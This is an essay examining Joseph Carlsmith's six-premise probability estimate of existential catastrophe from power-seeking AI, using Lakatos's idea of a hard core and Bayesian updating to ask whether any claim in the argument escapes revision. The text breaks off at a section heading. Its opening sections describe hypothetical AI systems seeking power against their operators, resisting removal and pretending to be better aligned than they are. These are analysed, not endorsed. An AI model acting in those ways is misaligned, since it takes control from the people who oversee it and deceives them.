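# Does a premise-by-premise probability estimate of AI risk have a hard core?

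## Carlsmith's six premises and the question they raise

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will permanently ruin humanity's prospects, either by killing everyone or taking control from humans for good. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) split one version of the case for this risk into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith thought even rough numbers were better than phrases such as "significant risk" because they make it easier for people to disagree productively.

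Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. It came out in April 2021, and a version with an author's note from May 2022 is on arXiv. The report was part of a project called Worldview Investigations, whose staff aimed to examine and write down the beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that they wanted a thoughtful outsider who did not trust them to be able to understand their views about AI, and then either come to agree or point out their mistakes. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, its instructions to outside reviewers of the draft, lists two purposes for the report: to set out and evaluate an overall argument for the conclusion, and to put rough probabilities on the premises and the conclusion.

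### Credences and the terms of the argument

The probabilities are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number between 0 and 1; in the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. A conditional credence is the credence a person gives a claim on the supposition that certain other claims are true. Suppose a cricket fan thinks there is a 30% chance of rain on Saturday, and an 80% chance that the umpires will call off the match if it does rain. The 80% is no forecast for Saturday, since it applies only on the supposition of rain. To get the chance that it rains and the umpires call off the match, the fan multiplies: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Longer chains work the same way. With a vertical bar for "given that",

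P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Carlsmith's chain has six links, and they concern a particular kind of machine, the APS system (the letters stand for advanced, planning and strategically aware). Such a system has three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
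- **Agentic planning.** It has objectives, uses models of the world to work out how to achieve them, and acts on the resulting plans.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as a planner for Carlsmith but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is a planner only if it chooses its outputs in order to promote objectives. "Today's world" means the world of 2021. A reviewer proposed a neater definition, on which an APS system can predict that certain actions would give it lasting power over its users. Carlsmith replied that he had meant the original wording to leave room for a future in which everyone's defences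 had improved too, so that an APS system might not gain much power.

Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. If a trading program loses money because it misjudged a stock, its behaviour is not misaligned, because it was still trying to do what its designers wanted. But suppose a program that runs an electrical grid is meant to supply electricity to two towns, and a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one in certain storms. That behaviour is misaligned, and perhaps very harmful, but the program is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted its operators' efforts to remove it from the grid.

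A system is practically PS-misaligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if its objectives would lead it to seek power in unintended ways on inputs it would in fact receive if deployed. Full PS-alignment is a stricter standard, which requires that a system never do this on any input the laws of physics allow. A system that would seek power in this way only in an emergency that never occurs is practically PS-aligned but not fully PS-aligned. Whether a system is practically PS-misaligned therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its design.

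Finally, Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in roughly defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction is the obvious case. A future in which people survive but have permanently lost control could also qualify, but that requires an argument, which belongs under the last premise.

### The premises and their product

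Each credence in the table is conditional on all the premises above it, and every premise concerns what happens by 2070. The right-hand column gives the running product of the credences.

| Premise | Claim | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% |
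| Alignment difficulty | Practically PS-aligned APS systems are much harder to build than practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 0.52 × 0.40 = 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and together do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 0.208 × 0.65 = 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | 40% | 0.1352 × 0.40 = 5.4% |
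| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 0.05408 × 0.95 = 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. Most of the reduction comes from the premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment, each of which cuts the remaining probability by three fifths. The premise about catastrophe hardly changes the result.

Carlsmith admits that the report supports some of its estimates in more depth than others. For timelines, it relies mostly on other people's forecasts. A model by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy gave a probability of more than 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070, and the forecasting site Metaculus gave 54% to parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040. Experts surveyed in 2017 gave a median probability above 30% or above 50%, depending on the question's wording, to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers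 by 2066. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but anything under 10% seemed "weirdly confident".

Carlsmith uses "incentives" more broadly than usual. If the cheapest way to make a table is to use flammable wood, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. So the premise can be true even if nobody wants a strategically aware planner for its own sake, as long as building one is the most efficient way to get the work done. Most of the remaining 20% covers the chance that collections of specialised systems do the work without adding up to an APS system. Carlsmith is wary of arguing that a task requires an ability because humans use that ability to perform it, because such predictions about AI have a poor record.

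Carlsmith struggled most with the premise that alignment is difficult. Developers using current machine learning methods search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, and they neither directly control nor understand the objectives that result, so full PS-alignment looked very hard. Practical PS-alignment looked less clearly hard, because training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot and ordinary testing should catch many problems before release. But a system might pretend to be better aligned than it is, and developers in a race might deploy a system they had doubts about. Carlsmith gave the premise a probability of 40%.

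The probability then rises again, to 65%, because it assumes that people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find dangerous ones much easier to make than safe ones. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith leaves a 35% chance of avoiding it because smaller failures ("warning shots") would probably come first and prompt a response, the systems' abilities might be limited, and everybody has a strong interest in avoiding mistakes on that scale. The 65% reflects his expectation that there will be many developers, some of them careless, and little international coordination.

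Carlsmith thought it far from inevitable that damage on the scale of six hurricanes would lead to the end of human control. One reviewer found "permanent disempowerment" hard to picture outside obvious cases, such as a machine government that kills or persecutes people. Carlsmith answered that it also covers futures in which humans are not persecuted but lack the resources and opportunities to pursue their ends. He gave the last premise a probability of 95%, but said he had not "thought about this one very much".

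### What the 5% is worth

Carlsmith asks readers to hold all this "very lightly". The central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations were salient, and high-end values for the premises raised the product to about 40%. The premises are also too imprecise for a prediction market, where someone has to be able to rule that a claim came true. For example, "much harder" has no defined threshold. Two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, though each can use a single interpretation consistently in their own estimate.

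If the credences that went into it are right, the product is a lower bound on the risk, because an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI could happen even if one of the premises is false. The cricket fan's 24% is likewise the chance of rain followed by a cancellation, which is smaller than the chance of no cricket because bad light can stop play on a dry day. Someone might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for the omitted routes, but calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled". Its small size implies that Carlsmith thought the list covered most of the danger. Carlsmith writes that learning that one or more of the premises were false would bring a great deal of relief, at least about the next half-century.

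Long chains can also make the total too low. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so a writer can push the total down by adding premises. People also find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, so they may set the later numbers too low. But a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a partial check, Carlsmith recast the case with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, and then in positive form, as an argument that things will be fine. The totals agreed, but Carlsmith concedes that this is weak reassurance from someone already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Carlsmith's estimate later rose to over 10%, the figure given in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

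### What could be beyond revision

Carlsmith readily revises his estimate, but on one well-known account of science, people can revise a great deal in order to avoid revising something else. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, held that scientists work within research programmes, each a series of theories with a common hard core. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that when a prediction fails, a programme's adherents decide to keep the hard core and change something in the protective belt, the auxiliary assumptions they need to derive predictions. When a planet strayed from its expected path, a Newtonian kept the law of gravitation and looked for another body that might be pulling on the planet. Lakatos thought this could be perfectly good science, provided the programme went on to predict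 new facts and some of the predictions came true.

No published work appears to have asked whether Carlsmith's argument has a hard core. Neither Carlsmith nor the reviewers took a position on this, and they might well reject the comparison with Lakatos, which is an interpretation. On its face, the argument is a poor candidate, because each premise has a credence below 100% and Carlsmith encourages readers with different forecasts to substitute their own. The question is whether anything in the argument is protected from revision if every premise can be revised.

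Perhaps the argument has no hard core. On this view, evidence can settle each premise separately, and anyone who turns out to be wrong about one has to revise their overall probability. Carlsmith's choice of 2070 fits this view, since the date was meant as a reminder that he and many readers should live to see the claims "falsified or confirmed".

The other possibility is that the argument has a core outside its premises. Carlsmith chose which six claims to list and which concepts to state them in. He also first set out a background picture in which intelligent agency is an enormously powerful force and building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". He assigns no credence to any of this, or to the instrumental convergence thesis, which is roughly the claim that capable planners with flawed objectives will tend to seek power because power is useful for almost any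 objective. He defends that thesis in support of the premise about alignment difficulty but does not list it as a premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the whole case rests on a strong version of the thesis, and that none of its leading defences establishes a version strong enough.

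## What a hard core is and how it differs from a strong belief

Thorstad's objection concerns a claim that Carlsmith defends but does not list as a premise. That omission alone does not make the claim a hard core, because every argument relies on unlisted claims, and most of them are ordinary beliefs that the author would drop if they were shown to be wrong. Lakatos used "hard core" in a narrower sense, which he set out in a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He argued against a simple picture of science in which researchers propose a theory, test it, and abandon it if it fails.

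### How scientists protect a core

The law of gravitation does not by itself tell an astronomer where to point a telescope tonight. The astronomer also needs the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies involved, a theory of how the telescope bends light, and the assumption that nothing else is pulling on the planet. Write C for the laws, A for all these auxiliary assumptions, and O for the predicted observation. If the astronomer looks and does not find O, the reasoning runs:

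- If C and A are both true, then O.
- Not O.
- So C and A are not both true.

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but logic alone can't identify which one. Mayo (1996) discusses this as the Duhem problem in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*.

Lakatos thought that when a prediction fails, scientists have already decided to blame A, the protective belt, and spare C, the hard core. He called this rule the negative heuristic. In Newton's programme, the core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Lakatos called this core irrefutable "by the methodological decision of its protagonists".

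Scientists also need some idea of what to change in the belt and in what order, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. In Lakatos's account, Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed sun. This broke Newton's third law, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning and let the planets pull on one another. He started to look anxiously at the observations only at about this stage. He must have known that the early versions were false, and he could foresee most of the puzzles that would lead to each new version.

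A policy like this can go badly wrong. Lakatos imagined a physicist who finds a planet off its calculated path and proposes that a second planet, too small to see, is disturbing it. Three years later, astronomers with a bigger telescope still see nothing, so the physicist proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the second planet. A satellite finds no cloud, and the physicist suggests that a magnetic field may have disturbed its instruments. No one ever has to give up Newton's laws, and Lakatos concluded that even a theory as respected as Newton's may rule out no observation.

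He therefore judged programmes by the predictions that came from revising them. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some fact that people previously had no reason to expect, and empirically progressive if at least some of those predictions come true. It is progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. The encyclopedia entry *Lakatos, Imre* gives an example of a bad rescue. The nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse believed that God created the world in 4004 BC, essentially as it is now, and he explained the fossils by saying that God had created those too. This removes the conflict between the fossils and his belief, but it predicts nothing new.

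Lakatos accepted that scientists may stay with a degenerating programme for a time, because some programmes recover. Chalmers, in *What is this thing called Science?*, notes that Copernican astronomy degenerated for about a century before Galileo and Kepler revived it. Lakatos thought the best reason to abandon a core was the arrival of a rival programme that explained the old one's successes and predicted more. According to Mayo, Lakatos also conceded that scientists can defend any core progressively. A good record is therefore stronger evidence about the work people did around a core than about whether the core is true.

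### Uranus and Mercury

In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not follow the path that Newtonian astronomers had calculated for it. Chalmers considers how they could have responded. They could have called the odd orbit the planet's natural motion, but that would have led to no new tests. They could have blamed an unknown fault in their telescopes, which would have been respectable if they had also said how to check for it. Or they could have proposed that the attraction between Uranus and the sun does not follow Newton's inverse-square law, under which the force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. On Lakatos's account, proposing such an exception would have meant leaving the Newtonian programme.

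The astronomers Leverrier and Adams kept the law and proposed that an undiscovered planet was pulling on Uranus. This changed only the belt, and observers could use it to work out which part of the sky to search. In 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet, now called Neptune, and the anomaly that had seemed to refute Newton became one of the great successes of the Newtonian programme.

Mercury's orbit also differed from Newtonian calculations, because its perihelion, the point closest to the sun, moves round slightly faster than they predicted. Leverrier again proposed an unseen planet, later named Vulcan, this time closer to the sun than Mercury, but astronomers never confirmed its existence. Others tried adjusting the inverse-square law. For decades Mercury remained one unsolved difficulty among many, and most astronomers went on using Newton's laws. Then Einstein's general theory of relativity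 gave the correct motion without an extra planet. Lakatos thought that only this success turned "a dull anomaly into a brilliant 'refutation'" of Newton's programme.

Einstein's success with Mercury was a problem for Lakatos's definition of progress, which required a programme to predict unexpected facts, because the planet's motion was already known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, which lets a known fact count as novel if nobody designed the programme's core to explain it. Einstein had developed his theory to solve other problems, so Mercury's motion counted in its favour.

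Uranus and Mercury both strayed from the orbits that Newton's theory predicted, and in both cases it was reasonable for astronomers to keep the theory and search for an unseen planet. They found Neptune this way, but the planet they looked for near Mercury did not exist. Protecting a core is therefore not a mistake in itself, and if a claim in Carlsmith's argument turned out to be protected like this, that would not show that the claim is false.

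### Four things that resemble a hard core

A person who gives a claim a credence of 1 will never lower it by updating on evidence in the usual way, because the claim is true in every possibility they still take seriously. Adhering to a hard core, in Lakatos's sense, requires no such certainty. He thought that probably every scientific theory anyone ever states will be false. He also thought it was rational for Niels Bohr to pursue his theory of the atom although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the claims at its core contradicted one another. A consistent person would give those claims a joint credence of 0, because they cannot all be true, but Bohr could still sensibly decide to work with them. A hard core is also easier to give up than a credence of 1. The mathematician Henri Poincaré held that scientists may decide, after a long run of success, not to let a theory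 be refuted. Lakatos objected that this left them no way to abandon the theory, and insisted that they might have to give up a core if the research programme stopped leading to new facts.

High credence is harder to tell apart from a hard core, because it too can lead people to blame the belt. Mayo discusses the philosopher Jon Dorling's example of a conflict between the moon's motion and a Newtonian prediction. A scientist starts with a credence of 0.9 in the relevant part of Newton's theory and 0.6 in the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction is too weak to matter. Using Dorling's figures for how surprising the observation would be in each case, the credence in the theory falls to 0.897 and the credence in the assumption falls to 0.003. The theory keeps nearly all its credence because it started out much more credible than the assumption, not because the scientist decided to protect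 it. If the starting credences had been reversed, the scientist would have blamed the theory. Enough anomalies of the right kind could also lower the credence in the theory a lot, whereas someone protecting a hard core does not have to keep track of their combined effect.

Definitions are safe from refutation for another reason, which is that they make no claim about the world. Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics examined the conjecture that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame made of four mitred bars gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A defender of the conjecture can reply that a picture frame is not a proper solid, and can say the same about every other exception. Eventually the conjecture covers only the solids for which the answer is 2, so it can no longer be wrong. Newton's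 law of gravitation, by contrast, is a claim about the world and could have been false. Carlsmith's definition of an APS system only sets out what the term means, so people can call it awkward or unhelpful but cannot refute it.

A hard core also differs from a presupposition, which is a claim that must be true for a question to make sense. Physicists before Einstein wanted to know how fast the earth moves through the ether, a substance they thought filled all of space. If there is no ether, the question has no answer, and physicists stopped asking it. A presupposition belongs to a question rather than a programme, and people can accept it just to see where the question leads. The same claim can be both a presupposition and a core. When experiments failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained away the result by proposing that moving bodies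 change their dimensions. He kept the ether, and was then treating it much like a core. Because the difference lies in how people treat the claim, a single statement of their argument may not show it.

### Four tests

Lakatos left no checklist for finding a hard core, but his account and these comparisons suggest four questions to ask about any candidate.

1. Do its adherents protect the claim by decision, and not because of the evidence for it? Strong evidence is a perfectly good reason to keep a claim, and someone who keeps it for that reason simply has a high credence.
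2. Do they direct adverse evidence elsewhere as a matter of policy? One case proves little, since the belt may really have been at fault, as it was with Uranus. A policy shows up over several cases, especially ones in which the evidence alone leaves it open where the fault lies.
3. Would giving up the claim mean leaving the programme? Chalmers's example is Tycho Brahe, who had the planets orbit the sun but the sun orbit the earth. Brahe kept a good deal of Copernicus's system, but he was no longer a Copernican.
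4. Does the claim guide new work? Newton's laws gave astronomers a reason to look for Neptune and some idea of where to look. A claim that people defend but never use to decide what to do next is closer to a dogma.

A claim must pass all four tests to be a hard core in the full sense. Claims that pass only some are still worth noting, because a claim can be central to an argument even if no one treats it as beyond revision.

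### Do scientists really make such decisions?

One objection to Lakatos's account is that scientists rarely announce that they will treat something as irrefutable. Alan Musgrave, who edited the 1970 volume with Lakatos, raised this objection in *Method or Madness?* (1976). Leslie Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, reports that Musgrave used the Newtonians as his example, and agrees that not all of them treated their core as irrefutable. The attempts to explain Mercury's orbit by changing the inverse-square law support this. Chalmers says these attempts violated one of Lakatos's own prime examples of a hard core, and doubts whether scientists ever made the decisions Lakatos described.

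A defender of Lakatos could reply that anyone who changed the law had left the programme. But if that is always the reply, no adherent can ever question the core, simply because of how "adherent" is being used, and Lakatos's claim about scientists becomes true by definition, as the conjecture about solids did.

Allan better explains why Newtonians were so reluctant to change the law. The area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so anything that spreads evenly from a point thins out in the same proportion. Newtonians already understood light and radiant heat this way, and later found that magnetic and electrical forces followed the same rule. If gravity did not, they would have lost an explanation they already had. This explains how the core survived without anyone deciding to protect it. It also makes the core look much more like an ordinary belief held for good reasons, which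 weakens Lakatos's position as much as it rescues it.

A claim should therefore pass the first test if people keep protecting it when neither the evidence nor the explanations they would lose by dropping it can account for this. They need not have declared that they would protect it. Such protection is harder to establish than a public declaration, and some cases will stay unclear.

Another objection is that cores change. The philosopher Larry Laudan preferred to speak of research traditions. According to lecture slides from NYU, one difference from Lakatos's view is that ideas can move in and out of a research tradition's core. Lakatos did allow for some change. He wrote in a footnote that a core develops slowly through trial and error.

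In one of Lakatos's own cases, it is hard to say whether later scientists kept a programme's core or replaced it. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measurements disagreed, and Prout's followers blamed impure samples. A century later, Ernest Rutherford's school made progress by dropping the assumption that chemical methods can always separate two different pure elements. Lakatos described this as stretching the concept of a pure element, and so as a change in the programme itself. For the third test, it is therefore sensible to date each answer, because something essential to a programme can become optional within a decade.

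Lakatos admitted, as Allan notes, that historians can identify a hard core only in hindsight. Allan complains that without clear rules they may pick whatever suits them. Verdicts on whether a programme is progressing can also be reversed. With Lakatos's encouragement, Peter Urbach argued in 1974 that research explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with research explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme became the more progressive of the two. Carlsmith's report dates from 2021, so any verdict on it has to be provisional.

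### Can a single report be a programme?

Carlsmith's report is one document by one author, but Lakatos appraised series of theories. He called it a "category mistake" to apply the word "scientific" to a single theory. He allowed in a footnote that people may call a single theory scientific if it improves on its predecessor, as long as they remember they are judging the outcome of a history. He contrasted Newton with Robert Hooke, who, in his telling, came upon a first simple model but never developed it. By that standard, a report that nobody revised or built on would not be a programme, however good its arguments.

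We can apply Lakatos's way of judging research programmes to Carlsmith's argument even though much of it is philosophical. In 1968 Lakatos judged Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic in a similar way, although Carnap was not trying to predict new facts. He thought Carnap had become absorbed in problems that his own programme had created. As Hartmann (2024) explains in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, Carnap set out to measure how far evidence supports scientific theories, retreated to measuring its support for particular sentences, and ended up asking only whether a person's degrees of belief are consistent with one another. Hartmann argues that today's Bayesians, who also study degrees of belief, are doing much better. We can judge an argument about AI risk by whether its later versions help answer the original question or mostly repair difficulties that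 earlier versions created.

Carlsmith's report would be part of a programme if it belonged to a series of works in which researchers kept some claims fixed while changing others, and used the fixed claims to decide what to study next. They would have to face some difficulty, choose what to revise in response, and repeatedly leave the same claims alone. Changing the numbers is not enough, because a forecaster who goes from 5% to 10% after reading the news has changed an opinion but may not have protected any claim from revision.

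Carlsmith's report seems to belong to such a series. It set out views that Open Philanthropy's staff already held and drew on Cotra's forecast, and a shorter version followed. Thorstad examines several defences of instrumental convergence, which suggests that others have argued for the claim outside Carlsmith's report. The programme is therefore most likely the wider body of work on power-seeking AI, with Carlsmith's report as one version of its argument.

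If that is the programme, assigning probabilities to the six premises does not by itself place them all in the protective belt. Newtonians needed claims from both the core and the belt to derive even a single prediction, and *Lakatos's challenge?* (2006) argues that the distinction between core and belt does not match the one between premises and consequences. We can find out whether anyone protects a claim in Carlsmith's argument, whether or not it is one of the six premises, only by looking at how he and others responded when evidence or criticism counted against it.

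## What Bayesian updating leaves in place

A claim can survive adverse evidence without anyone deciding to protect it. Bayesianism holds that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability and change with evidence in a definite way. If someone still believes a claim about AI after a prediction fails, these rules alone may explain why. A person who follows them and is certain of nothing seems to hold no belief fixed, though philosophers have disagreed about whether anyone can be in that position.

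### Does anything have to be certain?

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis wrote in 1946 that "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." His argument, which goes back to his 1929 book *Mind and the World Order*, was that calling a claim probable means that it is probable given some other claim. If the other claim is only probable too, it needs the support of a third, and so on. Lewis calculated the first claim's probability by multiplying the probabilities along the chain. Ten links of 0.9 give 0.35, fifty give 0.005, and an endless chain of them gives zero. Since many claims have a probability well above zero, he concluded that the chain must stop at something certain.

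Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who had left Berlin in 1933, replied that Lewis had left out half the calculation. A claim may be true even if the claim that supports it is false, so the full sum is

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B),

and Lewis had kept only the first term. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in a 1948 book and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis was unmoved, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless chain could settle on anything but zero. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without having answered.

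Suppose every claim in the chain has a probability of 3/4 if the next claim is true and 3/8 if it is false. The claim five links up from the far end then has a probability of 0.603 if the claim at the far end is certainly true, and 0.596 if it is certainly false. As the chain gets longer, both figures approach 0.6, and the claim at the far end matters less and less. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005), in *Probability without certainty*, conclude that Reichenbach's position is the general one, although they allow that Lewis's reasoning seems to suit some situations better.

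Carlsmith also multiplies probabilities along a chain, but he avoids Lewis's mistake because he wants the chance that all six premises are true, and the product is the correct way to calculate that.

Reichenbach's chain doesn't require certainty, but its calculation takes the conditional credences of 3/4 and 3/8 as given. Similarly, people take conditional credences as given when they revise their beliefs.

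### Two rules for changing one's mind

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey went further than Reichenbach and built a whole account of learning without certainty, which he called radical probabilism. As *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022) explains, Jeffrey denied that people have an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world, and held that they may change their beliefs without learning anything for certain. His slogan was "probability all the way down". Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005) add in *Probability All The Way Up (Or No Probability At All)* that people cannot get from probability to certainty either, unless their data logically exclude every alternative.

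The traditional rule, usually called Bayes's rule or conditioning, is for a person who has become certain of some evidence E. Their new credence in any claim H should equal their old credence in H given E:

P<sub>new</sub>(H) = P<sub>old</sub>(H | E) = P<sub>old</sub>(E | H) × P<sub>old</sub>(H) ÷ P<sub>old</sub>(E).

A cricket fan thinks there is an 80% chance that the umpires will call off the match if it rains. When the fan sees that it is raining, the fan should be 80% confident that the umpires will call off the match.

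Often, though, people learn something without becoming certain of anything they could put into words. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, describes somebody about to play a record of Shakespeare, who knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each a credence of about 0.5. A few seconds of the voice raise the credence in Gielgud to about 0.9. The sound gave the listener good reason for the change, but hardly anyone could say which features of it did so, and there is therefore no sentence E to use in Bayes's rule. Jeffrey's rule needs only the new credence in E:

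P<sub>new</sub>(H) = P<sub>old</sub>(H | E) × P<sub>new</sub>(E) + P<sub>old</sub>(H | not E) × P<sub>new</sub>(not E).

Suppose the cricket fan also thinks there is a 5% chance of a cancellation on a dry day, because of bad light. With a 30% chance of rain, the overall chance of a cancellation is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 28%. When the sky darkens, the fan's credence in rain rises to 60%, and the chance of a cancellation becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50%. The fan has learned from evidence without being sure of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science* credits Jeffrey with showing how to do this, which Lewis thought impossible.

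The fan's credence in rain has doubled, but the 80% and the 5% are the same as before. This is rigidity, the condition that learning whether a claim is true leaves the credences conditional on that claim unchanged, and both rules depend on it. Suppose the fan learns from the same weather bulletin that the ground has new drains. Rain is now less likely to stop the match, so the 80% is too high and Jeffrey's rule gives the wrong answer. Jeffrey proved that each rule is correct only when its conditions hold. He also noted that people can always satisfy rigidity by dividing up the possibilities finely enough, but they would then have to set a new credence for every possibility from scratch.

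Under rigidity, which conditional credences stay fixed depends on what the person is learning about. Carlsmith's 65% for high-impact failures, for example, supposes that alignment is difficult. If he learned only about whether alignment is difficult, the 65% would stay the same. If he learned that governments had agreed to inspect every powerful AI system before its release, the 65% should probably come down. Rigidity therefore doesn't build a hard core into the rules of updating, because a hard core is supposed to stay fixed whatever the person learns, and no conditional credence does.

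### Evidence nobody had foreseen

Both rules also assume that the person started with a complete list of the claims they might ever need. Hartmann calls this list the algebra and points out that a Bayesian can update only on a proposition that is already in it and already has a credence. But people sometimes meet claims that were not on their list, as when a friend mentions an ice cream parlour they had never thought about, someone in a policy debate makes an argument they had not anticipated, or a scientist proposes a theory that no one had imagined.

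Hartmann is not satisfied by the suggestion that the new theory was on the list all along, as part of the "catch-all" claim that the old theory is false. He objects that the catch-all covers any number of theories, and a credence in all of them together does not give a credence in the new one. He regards the fixed list as a strong idealisation. Philosophers and economists have studied how people should respond to becoming aware of new possibilities, but Hartmann writes that nobody has yet applied this work to changes of scientific theory. He leaves his own answer for another occasion.

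Some evidence does not fit on the list even though it is about familiar things. Hartmann's example is learning a conditional, "if A, then C", which many philosophers doubt is a proposition. He thinks Bayesians can handle such cases by extending their methods. A critic of Carlsmith might well argue, for instance, that if alignment is difficult, developers will discover this before they deploy anything dangerous. This conditional bears directly on the credence in high-impact failures given difficult alignment, but Bayes's rule in its simple form does not determine how far that credence should move.

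Six premises, each true or false, allow at most 64 combinations. A reader who only updated the probabilities of these combinations could become almost certain that all six premises are false, but could never conclude that the case needs a seventh or that one premise combines two different ideas. People do reach such conclusions, and they add to the list when they do. So the list does not protect any claim the way a hard core does, though it is a reason to ask separately why Carlsmith chose these six premises.

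### Dividing the blame for a failed prediction

Duhem's problem of where to put the blame for a failed prediction is easy to restate in terms of credences. With one theory and one auxiliary assumption, there are four possibilities, since each may be true or false. The failure rules out the possibility that both are true, and someone updating on it then has to divide their credence among the other three.

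Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, considers the moon's conflict with Newton's theory almost a perfect controlled experiment. Over the centuries the moon seems to speed up very slightly. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers celebrated a triumph. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The observation had not changed, but now it counted against the theory, and astronomers treated it as a minor embarrassment. They blamed the auxiliary assumption about tidal friction instead. (Friction slows the earth's rotation, by which astronomers measured time, so the moon would appear to speed up.)

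Dorling argues that the astronomers' credences required this, even though it looks like favouritism. The table shows the calculation behind his figures. It assumes an initial probability of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary assumption, and treats the two as independent.

| Possibility | Credence before | Relative probability of the observation | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true, auxiliary true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
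| Theory true, auxiliary false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.897 |
| Theory false, auxiliary true | 0.06 | 1/50 | 0.003 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.100 |

The last column is the product of the two middle columns, rescaled so that its entries add up to 1. The probability of the auxiliary assumption falls sharply because the only remaining possibility in which it is true is very unlikely.

The 1/50 represents how badly the rivals to Newton's theory did. Most of them also implied that the moon should not speed up, and the rest tended to predict far too large an effect. Dorling estimated that, of the credence a typical scientist of the time gave to the rivals, only about 2% would have gone to ones that could produce roughly the right effect without any contribution from the earth's rotation.

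The theory survived mainly because nobody had a better one. Its head start over the auxiliary, 0.9 to 0.6, mattered less, and a scientist with these credences the other way round would still have blamed the auxiliary. Dorling had once given the head start a bigger role, but when he swapped the two numbers and left the 1/50 alone, the theory fell only from 0.6 to 0.56, while the auxiliary fell from 0.9 to 0.067. Even a scientist who was 99% sure of the auxiliary and 90% sure of the theory would end up with 0.165 for the auxiliary and 0.75 for the theory.

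Theories without that defence do much worse. Dorling's example is Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would decline in the long run under capitalism. They rose, as almost every rival theory would have predicted. Marx also needed his auxiliary assumptions to be nearly certain, or he could not have predicted a revolution. If the theory starts at 0.9 and the auxiliary at 0.99, replacing the 1/50 with 1 lowers the theory's probability to 0.08.

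Dorling included a factor for measurement precision in his earlier treatment of the moon, but later found that it cancels out. The same pattern can therefore appear when predictions are rough and qualitative, as most of Carlsmith's premises are.

### Mayo's and Strevens's objections

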